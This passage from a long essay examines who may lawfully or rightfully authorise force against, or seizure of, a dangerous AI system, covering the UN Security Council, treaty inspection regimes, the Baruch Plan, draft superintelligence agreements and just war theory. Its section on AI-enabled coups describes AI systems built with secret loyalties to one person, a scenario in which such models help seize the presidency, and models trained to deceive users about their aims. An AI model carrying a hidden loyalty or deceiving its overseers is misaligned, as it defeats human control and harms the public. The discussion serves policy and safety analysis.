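States can also disagree about what a resolution authorises. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that Iraq's violations had revived the 1990 authorisation to use force, a reading that many governments and most international lawyers rejected. A resolution on the Norwegian system should therefore specify the facility, who may act, what they may do, and when the authorisation ends.

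A resolution needs nine votes to pass, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. Abstaining does not block it. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it imposes sanctions or authorises force. The United States could therefore judge its own case by vetoing such action against its own company, even though China would need the Council's approval to act.

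### What the General Assembly can do instead

China could then go to the General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN members has one vote and none has a veto. Under the *Uniting for Peace* resolution of 1950, the Assembly may recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. The resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and an unfinished training run is at most a threat to the peace. A recommendation would not bind anyone, and lawyers dispute whether it could make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful.

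The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that only the Security Council can order coercive enforcement. It accepted that the General Assembly could organise peacekeeping with the consent of the states concerned, as it had in Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956. Egypt ended that mission by withdrawing its consent in 1967. The Assembly could recommend sending AI inspectors to Norway, but they could not enter without Norway's consent.

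Since 2022 the Assembly has also met to debate each veto. An American veto would let other governments demand an explanation in public, although the United States could ignore them.

### Consent given in advance by treaty

States can create another kind of authority by treaty. Norway, for example, might agree to let inspectors into its data centres and to let an international body stop any prohibited training run they find. This authority rests on consent, as an invitation does, but Norway would consent before anyone knew which country would come under suspicion. It would have reason to accept fair rules because it might later accuse another state or be accused itself.

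Consent given in a treaty is harder to rely on when the government later objects. The African Union's founding treaty allows the union to intervene in a member state over grave crimes such as genocide. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to send it without the government's agreement. Burundi said it would treat the troops as invaders, and African leaders dropped the plan the next month. Lawyers disagree about whether consent in an old treaty can justify force against a government that now objects. The Institute of International Law has called for a fresh request each time, which suggests that it cannot.

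Advance consent works better for inspections. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities under agreements with the states that host them. But *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that the agency only refers violations to the Security Council, where a permanent member can use its veto to protect itself or an ally.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would avoid this problem by not using force. It would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified ones, and might stop exporting chips to them. Each country would write these penalties into its own law, perhaps as a condition of certification, so cheating would trigger them without a new vote. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it would not reach a secret military project, the kind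 a rival would fear most.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN Atomic Energy Commission with the best-known plan to put a dangerous technology under a treaty body without a veto. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mining. It would license safer work and have wide powers of inspection. A state that secretly built a bomb would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

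Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states banning and destroying the bombs before settling the controls. He also refused to give up the veto. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

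The timetable was one cause of the Baruch Plan's failure. Soviet leaders would have had to open their country to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and trust it to give them up later. Even if it did, American scientists would still know how to make more. Voting was another problem. The United States could usually count on a majority at the UN in 1946, so Soviet leaders thought it would control any sanctions they couldn't veto.

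Better drafting might not have saved the plan. Stalin already had a bomb programme and may have been unwilling to stop it on any terms. Congress was also reluctant to share atomic information, and a law enacted in August 1946 restricted its release even to Britain. The plan promised punishment for violations, but forcing the Soviet Union to comply could have meant a world war, whatever the voting rules were.

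A treaty that preserved an American lead in AI while opening Chinese laboratories to inspection would face the same objection that Soviet leaders raised to the timetable in the Baruch Plan.

### Draft agreements on superintelligence

Recent draft agreements are meant to take effect before superintelligence exists. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) used principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties to design a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely.

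The institute's draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. Members would have to declare any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These limits could not stay fixed. The draft cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could do with about 1.1 × 10²³ operations what had taken 10²⁴ two years earlier. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, a measure it acknowledges is controversial.

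American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and give written approval for any run that needed permission. A technical body would keep records and could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. If there was credible evidence of a hidden site, an Executive Council could call a *challenge inspection*, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The draft limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

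At first the Executive Council would consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so each could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft borrows the idea of challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. The institute's draft partly compensates for the veto by letting the two powers run their own intelligence efforts and see everything the technical body learns. A refusal would at least alert the other side. But the draft still allows the veto, which Baruch thought it essential to exclude, because it assumes that neither country would join without one.

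Under another clause, the coalition would presume that anyone who broke the limits on AI development without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so it would not have to prove what a half-trained model might do. The coalition would also treat a hospital group that trained an oversized medical model without permission as a threat to humanity, at least until someone corrected the mistake.

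Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. Countries could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project, so the decision to use force could return to individual states. This is a serious weakness on the view that only an international body can authorise force, because China would have to persuade the United States before inspecting a suspicious site but might not have to before sabotaging one.

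Under the draft agreement, countries that didn't join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members could spy on those countries' AI projects, and each member would promise to help, or at least not hinder, other members' reasonable efforts to stop them. Ideally, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

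Members may normally refuse to sell chips to an outsider, but the agreement would give them no right to attack it. They could try to close that gap through the Security Council. The Council's Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups, whether or not they had signed the relevant treaties. A similar resolution on AI could bind outsiders, but it would still need separate language to authorise force against them.

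### Penalties for a mistaken attack

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane instead propose, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), that states be allowed to use force against a danger that is not yet imminent, but be penalised if their claims prove unfounded. Writing after the invasion of Iraq, they argue that a fair rule on preventive force has to protect weak countries from unjustified attacks without ignoring the harm that doing nothing can cause.

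A state that wanted to attack would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would put its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance that an impartial body could investigate afterwards. That body would examine whether the state had told the truth and whether its force was proportionate. It would judge the states that had opposed action by the same standard. Either side could then face penalties, depending on the findings.

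Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, a state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures if the Security Council blocked its attack. To prevent powerful states from escaping their penalties, they suggest that a state could put money in escrow before it acted, as the United States and Iran did in their 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis. The Council could also treat votes on the investigation as procedural, so that the veto would not apply. Self-defence under Article 51 has much weaker checks, since the attacking state reports on itself and faces no set penalty for a bad report.

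Buchanan and Keohane accept the usual view that preventive force is unlawful without the Security Council's authorisation. Their fallback, a coalition of democracies, would go beyond present law because such a coalition has no legal power to authorise force in the Council's place.

### An alleged secret training run

Suppose China believes that the American company in Norway is secretly training a system to disable foreign nuclear forces. Its evidence is satellite pictures of new power lines, records of chip deliveries and an intercepted message from an engineer.

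Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, China would first have to find a varied group of states willing to make the contract. Suppose Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa agree. China deposits $20 billion and presents its evidence to the Council without naming its source. The United States replies that the electricity is for a larger commercial service, and Norway offers to let a technical team inspect the site. A sensible Council would accept Norway's offer before it considered force, and the case would end if the team found ordinary business software.

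Suppose Norway refuses an inspection and the United States vetoes any action. China could go to the coalition of democracies, but many of the coalition's likely members are American allies, and one might be Norway itself, so China would have good reason to doubt that they would judge fairly. The Soviet Union made much the same complaint in 1946. If the accuser were the United States and the data centre were in China, the coalition would be friendlier to the accuser, but that would hardly make it fairer.

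If China somehow obtained approval and acted, investigators would examine the machines, the training records and the last saved version of the model. They might find that China was right, that it was wrong but had good evidence, or that it had exaggerated. If it had exaggerated, Norway and the company could be paid from the deposit. If China was right, and the United States had known this when it told the Council there was no danger, the United States would owe a penalty instead.

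The investigation gives China a reason to avoid a missile strike, which could destroy the records that would prove its case. Cutting the power and sealing the building would preserve them. Even with those records, it might be unclear whether the model would have become dangerous. Investigators in Iraq could look for stockpiles, but an unfinished model may not yet have the ability that worried China. Those examining the model could test the saved version, but they could hardly finish training it to find out.

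The deposit would restrain a bluffing state more than a frightened one. If China thought it had a 60% chance of being right, its expected loss from acting would be $8 billion of its $20 billion deposit. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably accept that risk.

Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, objects that schemes of this kind pay too little attention to what happens after the attack. Whether a war is proportionate depends partly on the chance of a just peace, and preventive war may leave worse conditions behind. After an attack on the data centre, the company might rebuild it inside a mountain and the United States might double its funding. Buchanan and Keohane's review would examine whether China had been truthful and restrained, but it should also assess in advance whether the attack would delay the company for long.

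### Paralysis, great-power control and delay

Critics say the Council will do nothing when it matters most, since the states most likely to build dangerous AI have a veto. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". He argued that it is safer for the Council to fail than to order war against a great power. This is a good answer to the critics if the danger from the AI system is uncertain, but a weak one if the system really is about to escape human control.

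If the Security Council is blocked, states can still refuse to sell chips, negotiate inspections, strengthen their own networks and defend themselves against an actual attack. Authorisation also has practical value, because other states may be more willing to share the cost of a war the Council has approved. Buchanan and Keohane note that countries other than the United States paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved. Nine months into the Iraq war, which the Council had not approved, the United States was paying over 80 per cent.

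The complaint about great-power control is harder to answer. Norway and Kenya have no permanent seat on the Security Council, and they would have no vote on the Executive Council in the institute's draft. The institute defends the Executive Council's small membership as a way to decide quickly and keep both leading powers involved. In a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane examine the legitimacy of the Security Council and look for ways to supplement it. Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier AI places on the board of their proposed organisation. That board would be more representative, but it would have no power over a country that did not care about losing certification. Great powers can obstruct any scheme, so the best reason to prefer an international body is that it makes them argue their case in front of other states, including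 the one they want to attack.

Delay is a problem only for some threats. The UN Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened but took almost four months to authorise force, and a training run might finish in that time. Waiting brings better evidence, but it can also make a threat harder to stop. Buchanan and Keohane observe that this happened with Germany, which Britain and France had more reason to fear in 1939 than in 1936. A treaty could reduce the delay by approving limited steps in advance. For example, if inspectors could order a 72-hour pause on good evidence, diplomats would have time to meet before anyone used force. Such a rule could not help against a danger that did its damage within an hour of appearing.

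### The UN and US-China talks in late 2026

Three UN bodies on digital security and AI, all agreed in 2025, have no power to order an inspection, authorise a seizure or approve force. In July, UN members agreed to replace a temporary working group on the security of digital technologies with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to begin work in 2026. It discusses voluntary norms, how international law applies online and ways to avoid misunderstandings. It decides by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. In August, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is scheduled to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI.

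The United States and China announced their own dialogue in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of it, which are nearly identical except that the United States prefers the term "super intelligence". The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The governments would also have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

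Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times gave a more general account, in which Xi called for closer coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details or timetable (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

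The incident channel could still prevent a war if it let Beijing ask about the Norwegian training run before acting on a guess. The two governments could also agree to inspect each other's data centres. They could not authorise an attack in Norway, because neither can consent on Norway's behalf. If they agreed that a system there was a threat, they could make a joint proposal to the Security Council, where they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

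## The view that just purpose and accountable rule matter more than statehood

On this view, anyone who operates or seizes the AI system in the Norwegian data centre needs a just purpose, and the people they affect need some way to hold them to account. Norway's permission, an American order or a Security Council vote would not be enough without these. A government that used an AI system to hunt down a minority would have no authority over the system, and a movement without a state might rightfully seize it.

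This view has little support in law. A foreign state that armed such a movement would be using force unlawfully, as the United States did in Nicaragua, even if the movement's cause was just. Philosophers who hold the view argue about what people ought to do, and sometimes about what the law ought to become.

### From Aquinas's sovereign to the modern state

*Just war theory* is the study of when war is morally justified and how people may fight it. In New Advent's text of *Question 40. War*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gives three requirements for a just war. He lists the authority of a sovereign first, followed by a just cause and a right intention. In his view, a private person may not declare war, because he can take his complaint to his superior's court and it is not his business to call up the people to fight. Rulers may do so because they are responsible for the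 common good.

The rule also had a practical use in medieval Europe, where banditry and private warfare spread because so many knights and nobles claimed a right to fight. Church lawyers tried to contain the violence by reserving war for rulers who had no superior.

The argument about courts fails when the wrongdoer controls the court. A family that the government intends to kill cannot expect a remedy from that government's judges. Aquinas recognized part of this problem. In another passage of *The Summa Theologiæ of St. Thomas Aquinas* (1920), an English translation, he calls a tyrant's government unjust because it serves the ruler's private good. He concludes that disturbing such a government is not *sedition*, the sin of stirring up discord in a community, unless the people would suffer more from the disturbance than from the tyrant.

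As sovereign states replaced the overlapping lordships of medieval Europe, writers came to hold that only states could wage war. Wars against colonial rule weakened that assumption. Yitzhak Benbaji's *Legitimate Authority in War* explains that the requirement of legitimate authority, as people now understand it, also allows political movements to fight on behalf of stateless or oppressed groups.

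### Fabre's case for private groups

The political philosopher Cécile Fabre would drop the requirement altogether. She starts from *cosmopolitanism*, the belief that individuals are the basic units of moral concern and that states have rights only so far as they serve individuals' fundamental interests. If a state's right to fight comes from the people it protects, she sees no reason why only states could have that right.

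Fabre's argument belongs to a school of thought that Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, calls reductivist. Reductivists hold that the same moral principles govern killing in war and killing in private life. They usually rely on two justifications. A person who contributes to a serious unjust threat can lose the right not to be killed in defence of its victims. It can also be permissible to harm an innocent person if that is the only way to prevent far greater harm to others. Neither justification depends on a government's approval, so Fabre concludes that disorganised groups, and even individuals, "can have the right to go to war".

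Suppose a government uses a model to pick out members of a minority for execution. An officer who knowingly runs the model contributes to the killings, so the victims may use force against him if they need to. A cleaner in the same building has done nothing to lose her rights, so attackers who expected to kill her would have to show that the attack would save many more lives and that they could not wait until she had gone home.

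Reductivists still care how well organised a group is, because that affects its chance of success. Fighters who could neither run a frontier AI model nor safely switch it off would have a weaker case for seizing it.

A review of Fabre's *Cosmopolitan War* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that her conclusion is not new and does not require cosmopolitanism. Someone who thinks the right of self-defence belongs to individuals can reach it without accepting her views about states.

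Defenders of Aquinas's rule fear a return to private war. Osama bin Laden seems to have believed his cause was just. Aquinas's rule disqualifies him without any debate over that cause, because he had no sovereign authority. Fabre can answer that bin Laden's cause was unjust anyway. Her answer works well for judging him, but it will not restrain the next person who is equally sure of himself. However, Aquinas's rule might also disqualify a small group trying to stop a massacre.

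### Two meanings of authority in war

Parry separates two claims that writers often treat as one. The *restrictive* claim makes authority a condition of a just war, so a group without it may not fight even for a good cause. The *permissive* claim is that people who fight on behalf of a body with authority may do things that would otherwise be wrong. Suppose a soldier kills an armed guard while capturing a data centre in an unjust war. According to much modern thinking about war, he has done no wrong provided he attacks only combatants, though nobody would excuse a burglar who killed the guard on those grounds.

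Reductivists reject both claims. Parry shares much of their outlook but thinks each claim can survive in a modified form. He supports the restrictive claim by analogy with consent in ordinary self-defence. If Angela attacks Vicky, and Vicky competently refuses Rachel's help, it seems wrong for Rachel to defend her. A movement that fights for a people may likewise need that people's authorisation, even if its enemies have lost their right not to be attacked.

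Deciding whose authorisation counts is hard. Parry imagines the Welsh violently oppressing the Scots while France considers a rescue. If every British citizen had a vote, the English could block the rescue, although they were neither victims nor attackers. Counting only the Scots seems better, but bystanders also have a claim if the fighting would endanger them or send refugees their way. With an AI system, those bystanders may live far from the fighting. If the data centre running it also handled hospital appointments in a neighbouring country, patients there would have a stake in whether anyone cut the power.

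Majority rule may also be the wrong way to decide whether victims consent to being defended. In another of Parry's examples, kidnappers are torturing ten members of a religious group. Eight refuse a violent rescue because they are committed to nonviolence, and two want it. Parry thinks the rescuer may act, since the eight have no right to decide whether anyone defends the other two. But if one willing victim is enough, almost any movement could find one, so requiring consent would rarely restrain anyone.

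Parry suggests three differences between wars and this rescue. Wars often protect shared goods, such as political independence, which a majority may be entitled to decide about. They usually endanger the people they are meant to help. Harming bystanders is also harder to justify when the victims do not want the help. Parry admits that the idea needs more work. On this view, a movement may need broader support to use a captured AI system to govern a country than to stop the system from choosing people for execution.

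### Raz's service conception

Parry defends the permissive claim using the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority. On this view, an authority must help its subjects do what they already have reason to do. Its orders bind them if they would do this better by obeying than by relying on their own judgment. The orders replace some of the reasons the subjects would otherwise weigh for themselves. An authority can provide this service because it knows more than they do or because it can coordinate many people.

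Suppose a technician has to decide which machines to disconnect during a cyberattack. On his own he would get 20 of every 100 decisions wrong, and some of those mistakes would cut off hospitals. A command centre with better information would get five wrong. He should follow its orders, including the five that are mistaken, because he could identify those only by redoing the centre's work with less information.

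Parry applies the same reasoning to orders to harm people in war. Most accounts of why people should obey a government cannot justify obeying such orders, because a promise or a debt of gratitude would not outweigh the duty not to kill. On the service conception, a soldier may have to obey an order that does unjustified harm if a policy of obedience leads him to do less wrong overall. The duty lapses when the mistake is clear without long review, or when he has good evidence that his commander is lying or incompetent. An order to delete an ethnic group's medical records would be such a clear mistake.

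Parry concedes that many states, including generally legitimate ones, will fail this test for war as a whole. A state may pass it for some decisions and fail it for others. Officers who maintain a national AI system better than anyone else may have authority over how to repair it, but their skill does not entitle them to choose the government.

A bigger weakness is that the service conception does not require anyone to be able to remove the ruler. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* draws on a republican objection to judging states by the benefits they provide. If benefits were enough, a dictator who gave his people excellent laws would be legitimate, although they would be free only as long as he wished. Pettit quotes the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney, who thought that a man who "serves the best and gentlest man in the world" is still a slave. Raz's theory demands more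 than a count of benefits, but a faction that offered good management in place of elections would face the same objection.

### Democratic authorisation

Pettit's own test is whether citizens share equally in controlling what the state does. To do so, they need elections, but also courts, offices that check one another and ways to challenge a law. If a state passes, citizens should fight laws they oppose within the system, for example by voting, suing or publicly breaking the law and accepting the punishment. They may seek a new regime if the state fails the test and the harm involved in replacing it is acceptable.

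Accountable rule over a national AI system would mean that voters could remove the people in charge of it, and that courts and legislators could find out what it was doing and stop it. Elections would achieve little if the winners could secretly use the system to make sure they never lost.

A simple majority vote is not enough for this kind of control, since a majority can vote to persecute a minority. A country at war may be unable to hold a fair vote. Requiring a majority vote also works poorly across borders. Reglitz (2015), in *Political legitimacy without a claim*, argues that a strictly democratic view of authority leads to an impasse over global problems such as climate change and tax competition. A dangerous AI system raises the same difficulty, since no world electorate exists to decide for both Norwegians who host a model and Kenyans who use it.

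### Minimal protection of human rights

Allen Buchanan, who worked with Keohane on penalties for mistaken attacks, begins with a lower standard. He thinks a legitimate government must do a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone under its power, and must respect those rights in doing so. It also must not have wrongly deposed a legitimate government. Where democratic authorisation is possible, he thinks only a democratic government can be legitimate.

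This standard is useful in a civil war because outsiders can apply it to a rebel movement before an election is possible. They can check whether the movement feeds its prisoners and protects civilians of other ethnic groups. But people will disagree about how much protection is credible. For example, a ruler who used AI to watch everyone but imprisoned very few people might claim to have met the minimum.

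The rule against usurpers is hard to apply in a dispute between factions, because the faction that takes over will deny that the old government was legitimate. Good conduct so far is also weak evidence of how a group will behave later if it controls the only powerful AI system in the country. The group might respect people's rights for two years and stop once nobody can resist it.

### Ruling without human cooperation

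*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this basic limit on political power. In 1973, for example, the American attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers often refuse orders to help with a coup. If AI systems and robots could do these jobs, a ruler would no longer have to persuade anyone, and could later replace even the allies who had helped him.

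Davidson and colleagues discuss AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. The systems of April 2025 were far from that level. They estimate that by 2030 one company might be able to run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI worker that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The range is wide partly because estimates of the brain's computation run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

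"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. Institutions might install AI systems that openly put obedience to one leader above the law. Someone might build a secret loyalty into AI systems, which each generation could then pass on to the next. A few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves. The first two dangers matter most if armies and governments have replaced much of their staff with AI, but exclusive access is dangerous even before that, because a small group could use the systems to design weapons or hack into the army's machines.

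In one of their scenarios, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project. He fears Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The scenario is an illustration, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt it. Its likelihood depends largely on whether armies would deploy robots capable of a coup and whether auditors could detect a hidden loyalty. In 2025 researchers could train models to deceive users about the models' aims, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. An AI company far ahead of its auditors might hide a loyalty much better.

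Davidson and colleagues think safeguards could make the risk of AI-assisted coups very low. They want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and to include rules against helping with coups in the documents that set out how models should behave. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. A powerful leader might remove some of these protections, but a limit enforced by several institutions would be harder to remove.

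Someone who used AI to take power might lose that power to the AI if its aims differed from their own. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that such a person would have to trust the system and could not easily use people to control it.

The argument also applies to how outsiders judge a faction's claim to represent people. When thousands of people join an uprising, that is some evidence of public support, though some may join out of fear or for pay. If machines did the fighting, outsiders would lack even that evidence. The new rulers could also break a promise to hold elections without worrying that their soldiers would desert.

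### Officers who keep an elected government from power

Suppose an opposition party wins a national election. The country has an AI system that helps run its tax office, power grid and border defences, partly on rented servers in Norway. Six weeks before the new government takes office, a group of officers changes the administrator passwords. The officers say that the incoming president has promised to use the system against journalists, and that they will give up control after a new election.

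The officers fail the democratic test because the electorate has just chosen someone else, although they may speak for many of the voters who lost and their fear may be sincere. Under Raz's test, they might have authority over repairs and security, but not over who governs. Under Buchanan's test, they would be usurpers unless they could show that the incoming government had no right to rule. A campaign promise is poor evidence of that, especially if courts could still stop the president from keeping it.

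In *A Thomistic Just Rebellion Analysis of the U.S. Capitol Insurrection*, Moats applies Aquinas's ideas to the events of 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol to prevent Congress from certifying Joe Biden's election. Moats calls this sedition, an unjustified attack on proper political authority. The officers would be attempting something similar with passwords instead of a crowd, and might succeed more easily.

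They also have better ways to protect journalists, all of which would leave the elected government in office. They could publish what they know and ask a court to forbid the surveillance. The legislature could require a judge to approve every search. The officers could refuse to carry out an unlawful order.

The officers' promise to give up control is hard to believe while they hold the system that guards the borders and collects the money for the next election. If they were worried only about journalists, they could ask the supreme court to hold the passwords until the new government took office. Refusing would suggest they wanted to rule. If they asked Norway to accept their new passwords, Norway would have good moral reason to say no, although the law on recognising governments raises separate questions.

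Now suppose the outgoing president refuses to leave and orders the same officers to use the AI system to cancel the election result. The officers lock him out, keep the power grid running and give the passwords to the winner on the day she takes office. They have again taken a national system from the person legally in charge of it, but this time they are protecting the voters' decision. Their claim to act for the country would weaken with every extra day they kept control or every extra task they gave the system.

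### Insurgents who capture a system from a murderous government

Suppose a government uses its national AI system to identify members of a minority from telephone and bank records, and soldiers then kill them. An insurgent movement drawn mostly from that minority captures the main data centre, which holds the system's weights and the records.

The government fails Buchanan's test, and few people would call resistance to it sedition. Most of the country's citizens might support the government, but Parry points out that wrongdoers should not get a say in whether anyone stops their crimes. On Fabre's view, even a small private group could have the right to act.

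It is less clear whom the movement represents once the killings stop. Members of the minority in the capital may have opposed the raid because they feared reprisals. Many people in the majority took no part in the killings and depend on the system for wages and medicine. The movement has a good claim to act for the victims when it stops the searches, but that does not entitle it to govern everyone else.

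Litwin (2014), in *Who May Fight Just Wars*, divides the authority needed to fight into competence, standing and discipline, so that people can assess armed groups as well as states. For the insurgents, competence could mean being able to keep hospital systems working. They would have better standing if the people they claimed to defend accepted them. Discipline may be the hardest to maintain, because fighters who wanted revenge could use hospital records to find soldiers' families. If commanders could not prevent that, the movement would soon resemble the government it was fighting.

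Before the raid, the movement should consider milder ways to stop the killings. It could appeal to the Security Council, but a veto might block action, and people would die during the debate. Hackers might be able to corrupt the search tool without touching anything else, which would leave the movement little reason to occupy the building. If the only option was to destroy the whole system, the movement would have to count the patients and others who might die when services failed. If those deaths outnumbered the lives saved, Aquinas's exception for disturbances that do more harm than the tyrant would apply.

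Capturing the system is sometimes better than destroying it, because the movement could keep essential services running and preserve the search logs as evidence for a trial. But the movement should say from the start who will receive the system and when. It might promise control to an elected assembly, or to a UN mission if the country could not yet hold an election. Until then, it could divide the passwords between its own engineers, a hospital association and a foreign monitor, so that nobody could run a search alone. It could give investigators a sealed copy of the records and then delete the search tool. Since the movement might keep a copy of the weights, the handover should include inspections of any other computers powerful enough to run the model, and perhaps an amnesty for engineers who report hidden copies.

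### When every faction claims a good cause

If good ends could excuse a takeover, liars and mistaken people would claim that excuse along with genuine rescuers. The officers say they are protecting journalists, and Reeves fears the Pentagon will misuse his technology. The murderous government might claim that the minority is helping a foreign enemy. Davidson and colleagues also expect mixed motives, since people may seize power for personal glory, for an ideology or because they believe holding back would lead to catastrophe.

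A complete ban on takeovers would remove the excuse, but it would also require the minority to wait while soldiers killed its members. It is better to ask for evidence that people outside the faction can check. The insurgents can show witnesses, graves and search logs, while the officers have only a prediction based on a speech. Predictions are sometimes right, but almost any group can make one, and the people who make it may stand to gain power if others believe it.

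A good purpose also justifies only as much control as it requires. The need to stop executions can justify disabling a search tool, and perhaps temporarily holding a data centre. Using the system to police the country or choose its leaders would need a separate argument showing that the people living there had authorised it.

A critic might say this is too cautious when the danger is extreme. If Reeves was right that the president was about to start a nuclear war, millions might have died while Reeves sought authorisation. He would then have had a strong reason to disable the weapons. But he also took the presidency, which was not necessary to stop the war.

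Mistakes about who should rule could also become harder to correct. Ordinary dictators grow old and lose supporters. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals. If they are right, a takeover whose leaders kept their good intentions for many years could still do lasting harm, because people would have no way to remove those leaders if they later changed their minds or made a serious mistake.

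Rival leaders have a reason to agree on limits before they know who will control the strongest AI system. A governing party that expects to lose an election someday would benefit from a rule that no single office may hold all the passwords to that system. Davidson and colleagues want such protections in place before AI can give real help with a coup, because a leader who already had that help would have much less reason to accept them.

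## Who can consent when the government is disputed

In January 2019 two men claimed to be president of Venezuela. Nicolás Maduro had just begun a second term after an election that many governments thought deeply flawed. Juan Guaidó, the head of the elected legislature, the National Assembly, accused Maduro of usurping the office and declared himself interim president. The army obeyed Maduro, while the United States, Britain and about twenty other countries recognised Guaidó. If both men had asked a foreign company for control of a Venezuelan AI system, the company would have needed to know which of them had the authority to act for Venezuela.

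Lawyers use three tests to decide who can consent for a state when its government is disputed. *Effective control* is actual rule over the state's territory and institutions. (In the Nicaragua case, the phrase instead means a state's control of a particular military operation.) *Democratic or constitutional title* is the right to govern under the country's constitution or by the choice of its voters. *Recognition* is another state's formal acceptance that someone is the government. Usually the same people pass all three tests.

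Effective control is the traditional test. In 1951 the British foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told Parliament that Britain should recognise a new regime once it controlled most of the country and seemed likely to keep control, whether or not Britain approved of it. In 1980 Britain stopped formally recognising governments, partly because people kept mistaking recognition for approval. Most other governments have also stopped, according to Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026).

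The test suits foreign governments because they need to deal with someone who can keep promises, and a president in exile cannot protect an embassy or repay a loan. Its drawback is that a general can pass it by seizing power in a coup.

### The Tinoco arbitration

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army and navy to overthrow the president. He then held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, and introduced a new constitution. He governed until August 1919, when he resigned and left for Europe. The government that replaced him annulled his contracts, including an oil concession owned by a British company. It also cancelled banknotes for which the Royal Bank of Canada claimed 998,000 colones. Britain pursued both companies' claims, although it had never recognised Tinoco's government.

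The two countries chose William Howard Taft, chief justice of the United States, as sole arbitrator. His 1923 award, which the United Nations later published as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims*, held that Tinoco's regime had been "an actual sovereign government". For two years the courts had sat, the legislature had passed laws and nobody else in the country had claimed to govern.

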